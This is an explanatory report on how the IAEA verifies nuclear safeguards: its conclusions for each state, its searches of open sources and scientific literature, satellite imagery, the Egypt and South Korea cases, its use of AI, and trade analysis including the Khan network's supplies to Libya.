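Suppose a university in Calland publishes a paper on turning uranium into the gas used in centrifuges, and the experiment used uranium that does not appear in Calland's inventory reports. The group would ask for an explanation. Perhaps the accounting office overlooked a few grams in a teaching laboratory, in which case Calland would correct its report. If the answer was unconvincing, the IAEA could ask for complementary access and take samples. It would also have a reason to look again at the refused exports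 and the mine. (The IAEA's methods for finding such papers are a subject of their own.)

At the end of the year, the group writes a state evaluation report and recommends a conclusion. The director of the relevant division approves the report. A departmental committee reviews it and advises the Director General, who reports the conclusions for all states to the Board. These reviews matter because the group that designed the plan also judges the results, and may be slow to notice a path it left out.

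### The broader conclusion and the weaker one

The IAEA draws its strongest conclusion, called the broader conclusion, only for states that have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. Staff must have completed the necessary evaluations and found no indication that the state diverted declared nuclear material, and no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities. The IAEA then concludes that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities".

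The weaker conclusion is that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It requires only the first finding and leaves open whether the state has other material. The IAEA draws this conclusion for states with a protocol while it is still evaluating whether they have anything undeclared. It cannot draw a stronger one for states without a protocol, however well they cooperate.

For 2025, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still carrying out the evaluation for another 63 with both agreements, as the EU (2026) noted in a statement to the Board. The IAEA's figures for 2024, which the Japanese research agency JAEA has tabulated, also cover states without a protocol:

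| State's agreements | Conclusion for 2024 | States |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and protocol | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
| Comprehensive agreement and protocol | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 61 |
| Comprehensive agreement only | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 31 |
| Comprehensive agreement, with or without a protocol | None | 15 |

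So 92 states received the weaker conclusion for 2024, more than received the broader one. The 15 states in the last row had an outdated version of the small quantities protocol, an arrangement that suspends many safeguards procedures in states with little or no nuclear material. Under the old version, a state does not have to send an initial report, and the IAEA cannot carry out inspections. The IAEA used to draw the weaker conclusion for these states anyway. It has since stopped, which seems right because it had almost no basis for a conclusion.

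The five nuclear-weapon states are outside this comparison. For them, the IAEA concludes only that the material under safeguards at selected facilities stayed in peaceful activities, or that the state withdrew it as its agreement allows. In 2024, these conclusions covered a total of ten facilities across the five states.

The IAEA can draw the weaker conclusion about a state without accusing it of anything. Ukraine did not receive the broader conclusion for 2025 because, according to the EU, conditions outside Ukraine's control kept the IAEA from verifying some of its declared material. The IAEA found nothing in Ukraine that raised a proliferation concern. Iran's position is much worse, because for 2025 the IAEA could not draw any conclusion about material, including highly enriched uranium, that Iran had previously declared at several of its facilities.

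The broader conclusion can take a long time to reach. The IAEA first drew it for Morocco in 2024, although Morocco's protocol had been in force since 2011. The main practical benefit is lighter inspection, because the IAEA can then combine its measures under both agreements more efficiently and no longer has to pursue every technical objective for every path each year.

The savings can be large. According to the IAEA, the 53 states with these streamlined arrangements held 75 percent of all material under safeguards in 2014 and took up about half of the safeguards budget. The 55 states with only a comprehensive agreement held 2 percent of the material and took up more than 20 percent of the budget. Per unit of material, the second group cost about 15 times as much. Some of that gap probably has other causes, since the second group included Iran, where inspections were unusually intensive.

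If the IAEA wrongly draws the broader conclusion, the lighter inspections that follow are less likely to reveal the mistake. The IAEA reconsiders the conclusion every year, which helps, but the review depends partly on information from those reduced inspections. A finding of "no indication" is reassuring only to the extent that the IAEA was likely to notice a hidden programme.

### The dispute of 2012 to 2014

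The IAEA first used the term "state-level concept" in a report to the Board covering 2004. The disagreement became heated only in 2012, when some member states objected to the concept and, as Mayhew recounts, to how the Secretariat (the IAEA's permanent staff) had communicated it. Russia was a leading critic, though it had little at stake in its own inspections because it is a nuclear-weapon state. The dispute was mainly about how the IAEA would judge other countries.

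In September 2012 the IAEA's General Conference, the annual meeting of all member states, asked the Director General for a report. The report, GOV/2013/38, came out in August 2013 but left many members dissatisfied. The Secretariat then collected 18 written responses, held six technical meetings, and issued a much longer supplement in August 2014. The Secretariat's general answer was that the concept gave neither states nor the IAEA any new rights or obligations, and that staff would only adjust how often and how thoroughly they used measures the agreements already allowed.

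#### Is the method subjective?

Russia and others objected that a method based on "factors" about a state left too much to the opinions of IAEA staff. The Secretariat replied that the list of six factors was complete and that each was based on facts. GOV/2013/38 ruled out "political or other extraneous considerations". The supplement also gave examples of what counted as cooperation, such as sending reports on time, issuing visas to inspectors and answering questions.

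This reply answers only part of the objection. A late visa is a fact, but someone has to decide how it should affect next year's inspections. The final conclusion also depends on whether staff have found anything that the IAEA considers a concern "in its judgement". Still, some judgement is unavoidable once the IAEA looks beyond the accounts, and the older routine, which left less room for opinion, failed to detect Iraq's undeclared nuclear work.

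#### Does it discriminate between states?

Another worry was that the IAEA would inspect some states harder than others for political reasons. The Secretariat answered that the IAEA has the same general objectives for all states with the same type of agreement. Under a comprehensive agreement, these are to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. Inspections vary between states because their nuclear industries differ. The Secretariat also said it did not intend to shift effort from one group of states to another.

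The IAEA can fairly treat states differently if the reasons are technical. For example, a country with a large stock of plutonium should get more attention than one with a single research reactor. But the inspection plan also depends on a state's agreements and the IAEA's past conclusion about it, so a state that declines the voluntary protocol misses the chance of lighter inspection. A critic could call that pressure to sign, but a good defence is that the IAEA knows less about such a state and has fewer ways to find out more.

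Outsiders cannot easily check whether the IAEA treats states equally, because each state-level approach is an internal document. The IAEA discusses the relevant parts with the state concerned, but that state cannot compare its approach with those for other states. Publishing the approaches would solve this problem, but it would also help a government that wanted to cheat.

#### Should the IAEA use information from intelligence agencies?

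The supplement uses "third-party information" for what outsiders volunteer about a state. This includes reports of refused exports and information that governments collect through "national means", which in practice is often intelligence. Critics feared that a state's rivals could use such information to turn the IAEA against it.

The Secretariat replied that this was a very small share of what it used, compared with about 700,000 accounting entries and 2,100 Additional Protocol declarations a year. It also said that staff check third-party information critically and always begin any follow-up by approaching the state concerned. Some of the information had proved accurate, and some had lacked credibility.

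The small share is a weak argument, because one tip can matter more than thousands of routine entries, as it did in Iraq and North Korea. The Secretariat's promise to verify what it receives is a better answer, and it is more believable because the Secretariat admitted that some tips had failed verification.

Even if the IAEA checks tips carefully, two problems remain. First, a state may be unable to examine the evidence against it. In 2008, for example, the IAEA lacked permission to give Iran copies of much of the material about its alleged weapons studies. Second, governments with strong intelligence services may send tips mainly about their adversaries, which would then face more questions than equally suspicious states that nobody reports. Checking the tips the IAEA receives would not supply the ones that governments chose not to send.

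#### What has changed since 2014

The General Conference later welcomed the clarifications in the supplement, but Mayhew wrote in 2020 that the concept was still being debated. In 2019 the Secretariat began a project to make acquisition path analysis more consistent. The project led to the 2024 procedure, with its standard times, coverage goals and performance targets.

The changes respond most directly to the charge of subjectivity, because two teams looking at similar states now have less freedom to draw up different plans. Experts from the European Commission and 13 countries, including Russia and Brazil, helped develop the method. The involvement of Russian and Brazilian experts makes it harder to dismiss the technical standards as a Western invention, though it does not show that either government accepts the whole concept.

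The IAEA reports that the new procedure has produced consistent and reproducible results. Outsiders cannot verify this while the plans remain internal. Inspections have changed only modestly. The expected number of visits and other field activities stayed the same or fell for almost all the states involved, and rose slightly for a few.

By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied the refined method to 45 states, all of which already had the broader conclusion. It was still adapting the method for states without that conclusion, including those without an Additional Protocol. The IAEA has the most left to find out about these states, and complaints about unequal treatment are likely to be strongest there.

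## How open sources and scientific papers are searched

In the Calland example, a university paper described an experiment with uranium that did not appear in the country's inventory reports. Before the IAEA can ask about such a paper, it has to find it among the journal articles, news stories and company announcements published each day. Since the mid-1990s, IAEA analysts have collected this material in a database called the Open Source Information System (OSIS).

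### A paper's route through OSIS

At first the work was mostly manual. Analysts searched the internet, printed pages to PDF and ran scripts to upload the files (Skoeld, Courbon and Spence, 2018, *OSIS 2.0*). In early 2018 the IAEA launched a new version that automates much of this. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how it works and proposes a similar database about AI.

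The software searches the web for keywords about nuclear materials, technology and the fuel cycle. It retrieves news reports, government documents, company announcements, blogs, social media posts and scientific papers, and it can also collect photos, video and audio. New items arrive in batches twice a day. If the Calland paper had "uranium hexafluoride", the gas used in centrifuges, in its title, it would probably be in the next batch.

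The software then tags the paper with the country, any nuclear facility it concerns, the author or publisher, and the stage of the fuel cycle, which here is conversion. A machine-learning model also predicts how relevant the paper is to safeguards.

The paper then goes to the analyst whose group of countries includes Calland. The analyst confirms or discards it and corrects any wrong tags. For instance, the software might have filed the paper under a foreign co-author's country. Krawec reports that analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day on this work.

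Skoeld and colleagues consider it essential to keep analysts involved in judging an item's relevance, filing it and deciding who should see it. This is sensible because mistakes in these steps are hard to notice later. If the analyst discards the Calland paper or leaves it under the wrong country, the state evaluation group may never read it.

Otherwise the paper goes into the material for Calland's annual evaluation. The work it describes looks like an ordinary chemistry experiment until the group can check it against the inventory reports.

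### Volume and languages

In 2009, IAEA staff filtered thousands of items a day and reviewed hundreds of them (Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki, *Open Source Information Acquisition, Analysis, and Integration*, 2009). They also compiled more than 100 files on individual states each year. The amount of material has kept growing, and the staff is small by comparison. The whole Department of Safeguards has around 870 people, about 275 of them inspectors, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards*.

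Ranking items by relevance helps but does not solve the problem. As an invented example, suppose 5,000 items arrive in a day and 20 of them matter. A model that passes 90 percent of the important items and 5 percent of the rest would give analysts 18 important items mixed with 249 others. They would have to read about 15 items to find each one that mattered, and the model would still have missed two. Analysts could lower the cut-off to recover those two, but they would have more to read.

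A keyword search finds a paper only if the paper contains the search terms, as Parada, Martindale and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*. A laser physicist can write about "selective ionisation of heavy metal vapour" without using the word "enrichment". An experienced analyst will know many such phrases, but probably not in every language.

In 2009, the IAEA relied on multilingual databases, analysts with language skills and regional collection centres that member states helped to set up, but it did not have enough staff to translate everything. Machine translation has improved greatly since then, so finding a Korean or Persian paper is now harder than reading it. Barletta and colleagues also note that common search engines reach only a small fraction of the available information, which is why the IAEA pays for scientific databases.

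### What satellite images add

Commercial satellite images let the IAEA look at a place without the state's permission. It bought 556 images in 2017 and 1,768 in 2023, according to yearly figures Parada and colleagues collected. In 2025 it bought more than 2,800, an average of about 15 for each state with a safeguards agreement, although it presumably buys far more for some states than for others.

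The basic technique is change detection, in which an analyst compares images of the same place from different dates. A new building on a nuclear site should appear in the state's next declaration under the Additional Protocol. The state would have to explain fresh digging at a supposedly closed mine. Inspectors also use images to decide before a visit which buildings they want to see.

Some images show whether a plant is running. A working reactor gives off heat, which may be visible as vapour above a cooling tower or as steam where warm water flows into a river. With enough images, an analyst can estimate how many days a reactor ran and therefore roughly how much plutonium it made. A small reactor that runs on natural uranium produces about 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt of heat per day. If a 25-megawatt reactor ran for 300 days, the estimate would be:

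25 × 300 × 0.9 g ≈ 6.8 kg

That is a little less than one significant quantity. The estimate depends on images taken often enough to show when the reactor stopped, but clouds often block ordinary cameras. The IAEA therefore also uses satellites that pass over the same place often, and radar satellites, which work through cloud and at night.

Satellite images are much less useful for finding a centrifuge plant, which can fit inside an ordinary industrial building and gives off little heat. Analysts usually need another clue, such as a paper, a tip or a purchase record, to know which of thousands of similar buildings to examine.

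Since North Korea expelled inspectors in 2009, outsiders have had to rely on satellite images, airborne traces and seismic data, according to an article from Georgia Tech. They can often see activity at the Yongbyon nuclear centre, but without seals and cameras they no longer have a continuous record of what happened to the material inside.

### What scientific papers reveal

Scientists normally have to explain how they obtained their results, so a paper can contain details that a government would leave out of a declaration. The methods section may name the equipment, the supplier, the laboratory and the amount of uranium. The author list shows who works together, and the acknowledgements often show who funded the work.

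IAEA staff use these details to estimate how quickly a country could complete an acquisition path. A country that publishes a series of papers on fast-spinning rotors, for example, may be able to build centrifuges sooner than its declared industry implies, which would shorten the estimate. If a paper describes an experiment that used nuclear material, the state should have reported that material, whatever the experiment was for. The IAEA has also shown interest in software that measures how similar papers are, partly to match research across collaborating states.

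The last use gives the clearest results, because the paper is either consistent with the accounts or not. Evidence of capability is weaker, because many countries have chemists who could separate plutonium but very few of those countries do so in secret.

Analysts can also notice when papers stop appearing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American journals no longer carried work on nuclear fission, correctly concluded that the research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin about it. Many leading scientists in the field had stopped publishing at the same time. When only one small group stops, the more likely reasons are a lost grant, a retirement or a new topic. Such a gap can justify a closer look at the group's laboratory but is poor evidence of a secret programme. A government that classifies a project from the start may leave no gap.

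### Egypt, 2004 to 2005

The IAEA's investigation in Egypt began with published work. According to Arms Control Today, the IAEA followed up in 2004 on documents published by current and former staff of the Egyptian Atomic Energy Authority. The documents pointed to nuclear material and experiments missing from Egypt's reports.

The Director General told the Board what inspectors had found in February 2005. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2009), Egypt had failed to declare:

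- 67 kg of imported uranium tetrafluoride, a compound used in making uranium metal and enrichment feed
- 3 kg of uranium metal
- 9.5 kg of imported thorium compounds
- unused fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10 percent, some of which had gone into undeclared dissolution experiments
- the irradiation of uranium and thorium targets, which staff had then dissolved in three laboratories

The experiments on the targets were the most sensitive item. Irradiating uranium produces plutonium and irradiating thorium produces uranium-233, and both can be used in a weapon. Dissolving the targets is a step towards extracting them. But the quantities listed were small. The uranium tetrafluoride and the metal together contained about 54 kg of uranium, about 0.5% of a significant quantity of natural uranium. Egypt had no enrichment or reprocessing plant, and inspectors found no sign of a weapons programme.

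Egypt said that it and the IAEA had "differing interpretations" of its obligations. That explanation is hard to accept for imported uranium metal, since Egypt's safeguards agreement covered all nuclear material in the country. But deliberate concealment is less likely because the authority's own people had published the documents. Poor record-keeping, or a laboratory that did not know the rules, would explain the evidence at least as well.

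The investigation also did not depend on an Additional Protocol, which Egypt had not signed. Egypt should have included the material in its ordinary accounting reports, so the documents were enough to justify questions under the existing agreement. Analysts in Vienna could read the documents without any new right of access.

A few years later, in May 2009, another IAEA report recorded particles of highly enriched uranium in Egypt. Egypt thought they had arrived on contaminated containers for medical or industrial isotopes. Inspectors had not yet confirmed the source but had no indication that this explanation was wrong, according to Al Arabiya's *IAEA finds high-enriched uranium traces in Egypt*. A literature search would have been very unlikely to reveal these particles.

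### South Korea, 2004

The South Korean case is sometimes grouped with Egypt's as a success for open sources, but published literature had a much smaller role in it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), the Director General's report to the Board, describes four kinds of unreported work, which came to light in different ways:

| Unreported work | Quantity | How the IAEA learned of it |
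|---|---|---|
| Laser enrichment, 2000 | 3.5 kg of uranium metal used; 200 mg of enriched uranium produced | South Korea's first Additional Protocol declaration, August 2004 |
| Plutonium separation, 1982 | 2.5 kg of irradiated uranium; South Korea expected less than 40 mg of plutonium in the solution | Particles in IAEA samples from 1997, confirmed in 2003 |
| Production of uranium metal, 1980s | About 154 kg | Inspections in 2004 |
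| Chemical enrichment, 1979 to 1981 | 700 g of uranium oxide | An IAEA enquiry based on open sources, answered in October 2004 |

#### The laser experiments

The experiments took place at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI). Papers published by its scientists showed that they had long used lasers to separate the isotopes of other elements. The Nautilus Institute's *The South Korean Laser Isotope Separation Experience*, a survey of the open literature, quotes the view that a laboratory able to enrich ytterbium, a metal, could enrich uranium with the same equipment.

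In December 2002 and again in April 2003, the IAEA asked to visit KAERI's laser centre to confirm what kind of work it did. South Korea refused both times. The Director General did not say in his report what had raised the question. Published papers may well have raised it, but they could not show whether South Korea was right in saying that the laser programme used no nuclear material. A paper about ytterbium could be entirely accurate even if the same laboratory was also working on uranium.

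South Korea's Additional Protocol entered into force on 19 February 2004. Inspectors visited the centre in March, but the authorities would not let them take samples until South Korea had submitted its declaration on research. South Korea submitted the declaration on 23 August and disclosed the experiments with it. It said that the government had learned of them only in June. An inspection team arrived a week after the disclosure.

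The scientists had enriched the uranium to an average of 10.2 percent and in places to 77 percent. The 200 mg they produced contained about 20 mg of uranium-235, less than a millionth of a significant quantity. Later enquiries suggested that at least ten related experiments had taken place between 1993 and 2000, involving about 14 scientists. South Korea said that only KAERI's president had authorised the experiments.

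South Korea's duty to report this uranium dated from 1975, before the protocol. But the protocol required the government to describe its enrichment research by a deadline, and officials presumably had to ask KAERI what it had done. It also gave KAERI reason to answer honestly, because inspectors would soon be able to take samples from the laboratory, and traces of uranium would have contradicted a false account. Without the protocol, the disclosure would probably have come later, if at all.

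#### The plutonium, the metal and the old enrichment test

The plutonium case began in November 1997, when the IAEA found two particles of slightly irradiated uranium with plutonium in environmental samples from shielded rooms at a research reactor in Seoul. Sampling such rooms was still fairly new, so staff treated the result with caution. South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium work when the IAEA raised the matter in December 1999. More samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and in March 2004 South Korea admitted that scientists had irradiated a small fuel assembly and dissolved it in 1982. It had reported the assembly to the IAEA as discarded and never irradiated.

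Inspectors learned of the uranium metal while tracing the material for the laser experiments. They verified the remaining 133 kg but could not confirm how much the laboratories had made, because South Korea had dismantled them in 1994. Samples also contradicted South Korea's claim that some material came from a former coal mine. The material was depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment and doesn't occur in a mine.

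The chemical enrichment test is therefore the only one of the four activities that the Director General's report credits to open sources. It was the oldest and technically the least successful, with a product containing 0.72 percent uranium-235, compared with 0.71 percent in natural uranium. Still, the discovery shows that an analyst can find a record of an experiment more than 20 years later, when the equipment is gone and there may be little left to sample.

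#### The outcome

In November 2004 the IAEA Board called South Korea's failure to report the work a matter of "serious concern". It also noted that the quantities were not significant, that nothing suggested the experiments had continued, and that South Korea was cooperating. The Board did not refer the case to the Security Council.

Goldschmidt, a former head of the Department of Safeguards, later asked in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* whether South Korea and Egypt had been in non-compliance and, if so, why the Board had not reported them. He wanted the Board to settle what the term meant. His question is fair, because analysts can show that a state omitted something, but the governments on the Board decide whether the omission was non-compliance.

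### False and planted material

A government that knows analysts read the literature can try to mislead them. It could publish a paper that makes a sensitive project look harmless, or plant a document that falsely implicates a rival. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation*, a paper for an IAEA symposium, includes scientific literature among the sources at risk.

In 2003 the IAEA found that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forged. Parada and colleagues quote former Director General Mohamed ElBaradei on the methods that can expose false material, which included "google searches and common sense". Those methods work well against careless forgers, but generative AI makes convincing fake papers, images and video easier to produce.

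Satellite images can also be faked. Parada and colleagues describe how a Swedish state agency hid a government headquarters on aerial photographs by covering it with artificial trees and fields. A state could use AI to add a building to an image or remove one. The IAEA reduces the risk by choosing many images directly from commercial providers' catalogues, since a forger would then have to alter the provider's own files. Images that other governments volunteer need more checking.

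The main defence against false information is to compare each item with independent evidence. This is difficult because ten websites repeating one false story can look like ten sources, so analysts have to trace the claim back to where it began. Giving the state a chance to explain also helps protect an innocent government from a forged document. But a false alarm still uses up analysts' time and can make the state less willing to cooperate.

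### How the IAEA uses AI

The IAEA already uses machine learning to sort open sources, as in the ranking step of OSIS. *The IAEA's Innovative Approach to Address the Challenges* (Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude, 2024) describes models that assess an item's relevance and classify it. The IAEA has also tested a classifier that matches documents to the parts of the fuel cycle in its Physical Model.

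Other tools handle information from states and inspections. By mid-2025, the agency had authorised software that reviews surveillance images at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. Staff also had a large language model chatbot, mainly for administrative work. It runs offline on the IAEA's own computers, which is important because staff handle confidential declarations. Even a question typed into an outside service could reveal which state the IAEA was worried about.

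In January 2025 the IAEA brought 30 outside experts to Vienna to discuss what to do next. The summary, the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), suggests exploring several tools:

- systems that retrieve passages from trusted documents and give them to a language model, so that an analyst can check its answer against the source
- knowledge graphs, which store links between people, laboratories, equipment and places
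- models that work with both text and images, for example to search large document collections or spot unexpected movements in surveillance footage
- internal tests of how well AI analyses satellite images under safeguards conditions

The retrieval systems seem the most useful for literature searches. An analyst could ask which laboratories in Calland had published on fluorine chemistry and get a list of papers, including some that don't contain the expected keywords. However, if the relevant paper is missing from the library, the system may give a confident-sounding answer based on the wrong papers.

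Training data is particularly scarce for satellite analysis. Developers can collect many pictures of airports, but few secret enrichment plants are known, and the next one may look different. A model can still save time by flagging new construction, but deciding what the building is for requires much more evidence.

The workshop summary states that AI cannot replace analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. Some of its reasons are already out of date, such as the claim that AI does not reason. Models are far more capable now, although they still sometimes invent facts. Director General Grossi has still kept to the same position. According to Citizen Portal, he rejected the idea that the IAEA blindly follows "some mysterious AI platform" and said that AI helps filter and order sources while inspectors draw the conclusions.

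A better reason for this policy is that the IAEA must be able to explain its questions to the state concerned. Calland's officials could respond to an analyst who showed them a paragraph in a paper and the inventory report that should have listed the same uranium, but not to one who showed them only a relevance score of 0.93.

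## How trade records reveal nuclear procurement

Trade analysis is the study of exports, imports and attempted purchases for signs of undeclared activity. A published paper can show what Calland's chemists know, but to build a secret plant they would also need equipment, and few countries make all of it at home. Someone would have to ask foreign firms for valves, high-strength steel or measuring instruments, and each request could leave a record outside Calland's control.

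### Four kinds of trade record

| Record | Contents | Who holds it | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export reports under the Additional Protocol | The item, quantity, date and intended place of use | The exporting state and the IAEA | Goods not on Annex II; exports from states without a protocol |
| National customs statistics | Monthly or yearly totals by country and type of goods | Statistics offices and the United Nations, which publish them | Company names, single shipments, the buyer's purpose |
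| Commercial shipment records | Description, quantity, value, date and port, sometimes with the parties' names | Private firms that sell access | Countries that release no such data; anything the trader described falsely |
| Suppliers' reports of suspicious enquiries | The item wanted, its specification and who asked | The supplier, its government and, if they share it, the IAEA | Enquiries that suppliers did not notice or chose not to report |

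Export reports are the only trade records that states are legally required to send the IAEA, and they cover a narrow range of goods. *States' Reporting of Annex II Exports (AP) and the Significance for Safeguards* (Sevini, Idinger and colleagues, 2014) traces Annex II to an early control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments agree on which nuclear exports to restrict. The group has since revised its list, but Annex II does not change automatically. Dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, would often be easier for a secret programme to buy, and many of them are not on Annex II.

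Customs statistics and shipment records both begin as the form a trader files with customs. According to *Understanding nuclear trade*, by Versino, Cojazzi and Contini, some governments release the individual forms, and private firms sell access to them. Statistics offices add the forms up into totals. As of 2010, the shipment records available for the United States, the United Kingdom and Spain covered only imports, so an analyst could not use them to see what American firms had sold to Calland.

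In the European Union and some other countries, statistics offices also withhold figures that would expose a single firm's shipment. This protects the firm, but it can hide shipments that safeguards analysts would want to see, such as a lone shipment of unusual equipment to a country that rarely buys it.

Stewart (2014), in *Open Source and Trade Data for Non-proliferation*, lists two further sources: intelligence and law-enforcement files on particular procurement attempts, and the tenders that a programme publishes when it wants to buy something. Calland is unlikely to advertise for centrifuge parts, but one of its state laboratories might publish a tender for a vacuum furnace without considering who would read it.

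### Why a refused purchase matters

If a firm turns down a suspicious enquiry, or its government denies it an export licence, no goods cross a border and customs statistics contain no record of the attempted purchase.

An enquiry can reveal as much as a sale, even if no sale follows. Suppose a trading company in Calland asks a manufacturer for 200 tubes of maraging steel, a very strong alloy, and specifies the diameter and wall thickness. An engineer could compare those dimensions with known centrifuge designs. If the sale had gone ahead, the customs entry might have listed only "steel tubes" and a weight. The enquiry also comes before Calland has the tubes.

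*Analysis of Nuclear Relevant Information on International Procurement and Industrial Activities* (Marinova, 2014) reports that several states give the IAEA the complete original details of these procurement enquiries. It adds that the enquiries may not adequately declare what the goods are for. An analyst therefore learns more from the goods' specification than from the buyer's explanation.

It is harder to work out how much the buyer wants. If the trading company asks six manufacturers for the same 200 tubes, their reports will add up to 1,200, even though the buyer wants only 200. A more careful buyer might split an order for 200 tubes among five firms, asking each for 40, so that no single order looks large. To tell these cases apart, the analyst has to compare specifications, dates and contact details, which is possible only if several suppliers report.

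A refusal is also weak evidence of bad intent. Firms turn customers away over poor credit or missing paperwork, and some avoid whole countries because of sanctions. A single refused order for steel tubes would justify searching for related purchases, but little more.

### Matching exports with imports

Two governments usually record each shipment, one as an export and the other as an import. The IAEA routinely matches exporting and importing states' reports of nuclear material transfers. Analysts can try the same with ordinary trade data, but the results are much messier.

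Suppose that an invented country, Veldia, reports exporting 120 pressure transducers to Calland in one year, worth $120,000. These are electronic pressure gauges, and some types can measure the uranium gas in a centrifuge plant. Calland reports importing only 40. Before anyone suspects Calland of hiding 80 transducers, an analyst should consider several innocent explanations:

| Explanation | How it could produce the gap | What to check |
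|---|---|---|
| Re-export | 80 transducers passed through Calland to a third country, and Calland counted only those that stayed | Whether another country reports importing about 80 |
| Different customs codes | Calland's customs officers recorded 80 of them as parts for chemical machinery | Whether Calland's imports from Veldia rose under related codes |
| Delay | 80 left Veldia in December and arrived in January | The following year's figures |
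| Valuation | The exporter gave the price at departure, and the importer added freight and insurance | Whether the values differ by a normal freight charge |
| Units | Calland counted 40 boxes, each holding three transducers | The total value of Calland's imports |

Recorded values can help test explanations for a gap between two counts of the same items, although differences in valuation cannot cause the gap. Veldia's price is $1,000 per transducer. If freight and insurance add 8 percent, 40 transducers should appear in Calland's figures at about $43,200, and 120 at about $129,600. If Calland reports 40 items worth $129,600, all 120 transducers probably arrived and someone counted boxes instead of individual transducers.

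If Calland's figure is close to $43,200, 80 transducers are still missing from its records. The analyst would then ask:

- Which company in Calland received the goods, and does it have a factory that could use 120 transducers?
- Do shipment records show the transducers going to a different address?
- Has the same company asked other suppliers for vacuum pumps, special valves or high-strength steel?
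- Does anything in Calland's nuclear declarations explain the purchase?

The IAEA could also ask Calland directly, but pressure transducers are not on Annex II, so a clear answer would depend largely on Calland's goodwill.

Matching can expose a false record only if the other side's record is different. If the seller and the buyer both describe the transducers as spare parts for a brewery, their records will agree. The records will also agree if a front company in a third country buys the goods openly and then smuggles them into Calland. Veldia and the third country would report the same 120 transducers, and Calland would not appear in either record.

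Some databases also remove the mismatches. A French research institute publishes a version of the United Nations trade figures that reconciles each pair of reports, allowing for differences in valuation and in how reliably each country reports. This gives economists a cleaner picture of world trade, but an analyst looking for missing goods needs the original figures because the mismatches may be the evidence.

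### Why customs codes rarely isolate dual-use goods

Customs services classify goods with the Harmonized System, an international list of about 5,000 product groups with six-digit codes. It was designed for collecting tariffs and compiling statistics, and most of the groups are far too broad for nuclear analysis. For example, code 9026.20 covers instruments for measuring the pressure of liquids or gases, so a pressure transducer that meets the export-control specification has the same code as a cheap boiler gauge.

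Price can help separate them. Versino and colleagues give a market price of about $1,000 for a controlled transducer, well above that of an ordinary gauge and well below that of the most sophisticated instruments. They took two years of exports to one country under this code and kept only the monthly figures with an average price between $800 and $1,200. The filter left a much smaller set of transactions for an analyst to investigate.

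This works for individual shipments and for months with little trade, but an average can easily hide a small purchase. If a country imports 10 controlled transducers at $1,000 and 990 ordinary gauges at $20 in the same month, the average price is:

(10 × $1,000 + 990 × $20) ÷ 1,000 = $29.80

The filter would discard that month. A buyer could also evade it by declaring a false price.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has built several tools to help with customs codes. One is The Big Table, which links export-control lists, technical handbooks and the Harmonized System. An analyst who searches for "pressure transducers" gets the legal definition, the matching entries in other control lists, and the customs codes an exporter would most likely use. Analysts can also add notes, such as that code 9026.20 is worth checking at around $1,000 per item.

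The IAEA's trade analysts were using The Big Table by 2010. The JRC later connected it to the IAEA's Physical Model, according to *Tools for trade analysis and open source information monitoring for nonproliferation* (2015), so an analyst can start from a step such as centrifuge enrichment, find the equipment it requires, and look up the codes. This saves a lot of reading, but the codes are still just as broad.

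Versino, Heine and colleagues (2023), in *Nuclear Trade Atlas 2016–2020*, tried to measure how much each code reveals. They asked experts for rough estimates of two quantities and multiplied them:

chance that trade under a code is nuclear = share of that trade that consists of the controlled item × share of the controlled item's uses that are nuclear

As a hypothetical example, if 2 percent of the trade under a customs code is controlled transducers, and 5 percent of those go to nuclear plants, then controlled transducers for nuclear plants make up only 0.1 percent of that trade. An analyst who investigated 1,000 shipments of equal size would expect to find one such purchase, and it might well be legitimate.

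Only 17 commodities scored high enough to enter the atlas. Uranium ore, natural and enriched uranium, reactors and fresh reactor fuel were rated highest for relevance. The code for isotope-separation machinery was rated only medium, and nickel powder, tungsten and tantalum articles were rated low. Pressure transducers, carbon fibre and vacuum pumps are not in the atlas.

So the codes work best for uranium and reactors, which states with a safeguards agreement mostly have to declare anyway, and worst for the industrial goods that a secret centrifuge programme would need to import. Estimates of diverted AI chips face a similar problem.

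### The Khan network and Libya

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor in the 1970s and took designs back to Pakistan. He led the country's enrichment programme and later, with a group of foreign businessmen, sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges. A factory in Malaysia made many of the parts, firms in Turkey supplied motors and electronics, and middlemen in Dubai arranged shipments.

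In October 2003, Western authorities diverted a German-owned ship, the BBC China, to Italy and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya announced in December that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme. Over the following months it showed inspectors its equipment and disclosed weapon design documents from the network.

Tarvainen (2009) recalls in *Unfair Trade* that some governments had been following signs of the Libyan programme for a while, and that the IAEA had also noticed weak indications but did not know whether they were important. Tarvainen ran the IAEA's trade analysis unit, so he had good reason to stress the need for it, but he was also admitting that the agency had missed the significance of its own information.

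The trade records of the time would probably not have exposed the Libyan order by themselves. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates, which includes Dubai, had an Additional Protocol, so neither had to report exports of centrifuge parts. In customs statistics, the parts could have passed for ordinary machined metal going from Malaysia to Dubai. The Malaysian company said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. The two countries' figures could have matched without showing that the parts were bound for Libya.

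There was a better opportunity further back in the supply chain. The factory needed aluminium and machine tools, and the network had to find people to make motors and electronics. Any supplier who became suspicious could have reported an enquiry. But separate reports from Turkey and Malaysia would have meant little until someone put them together, and the IAEA organised its evaluations by state, so the analysts working on Malaysia had no particular reason to think about Libya.

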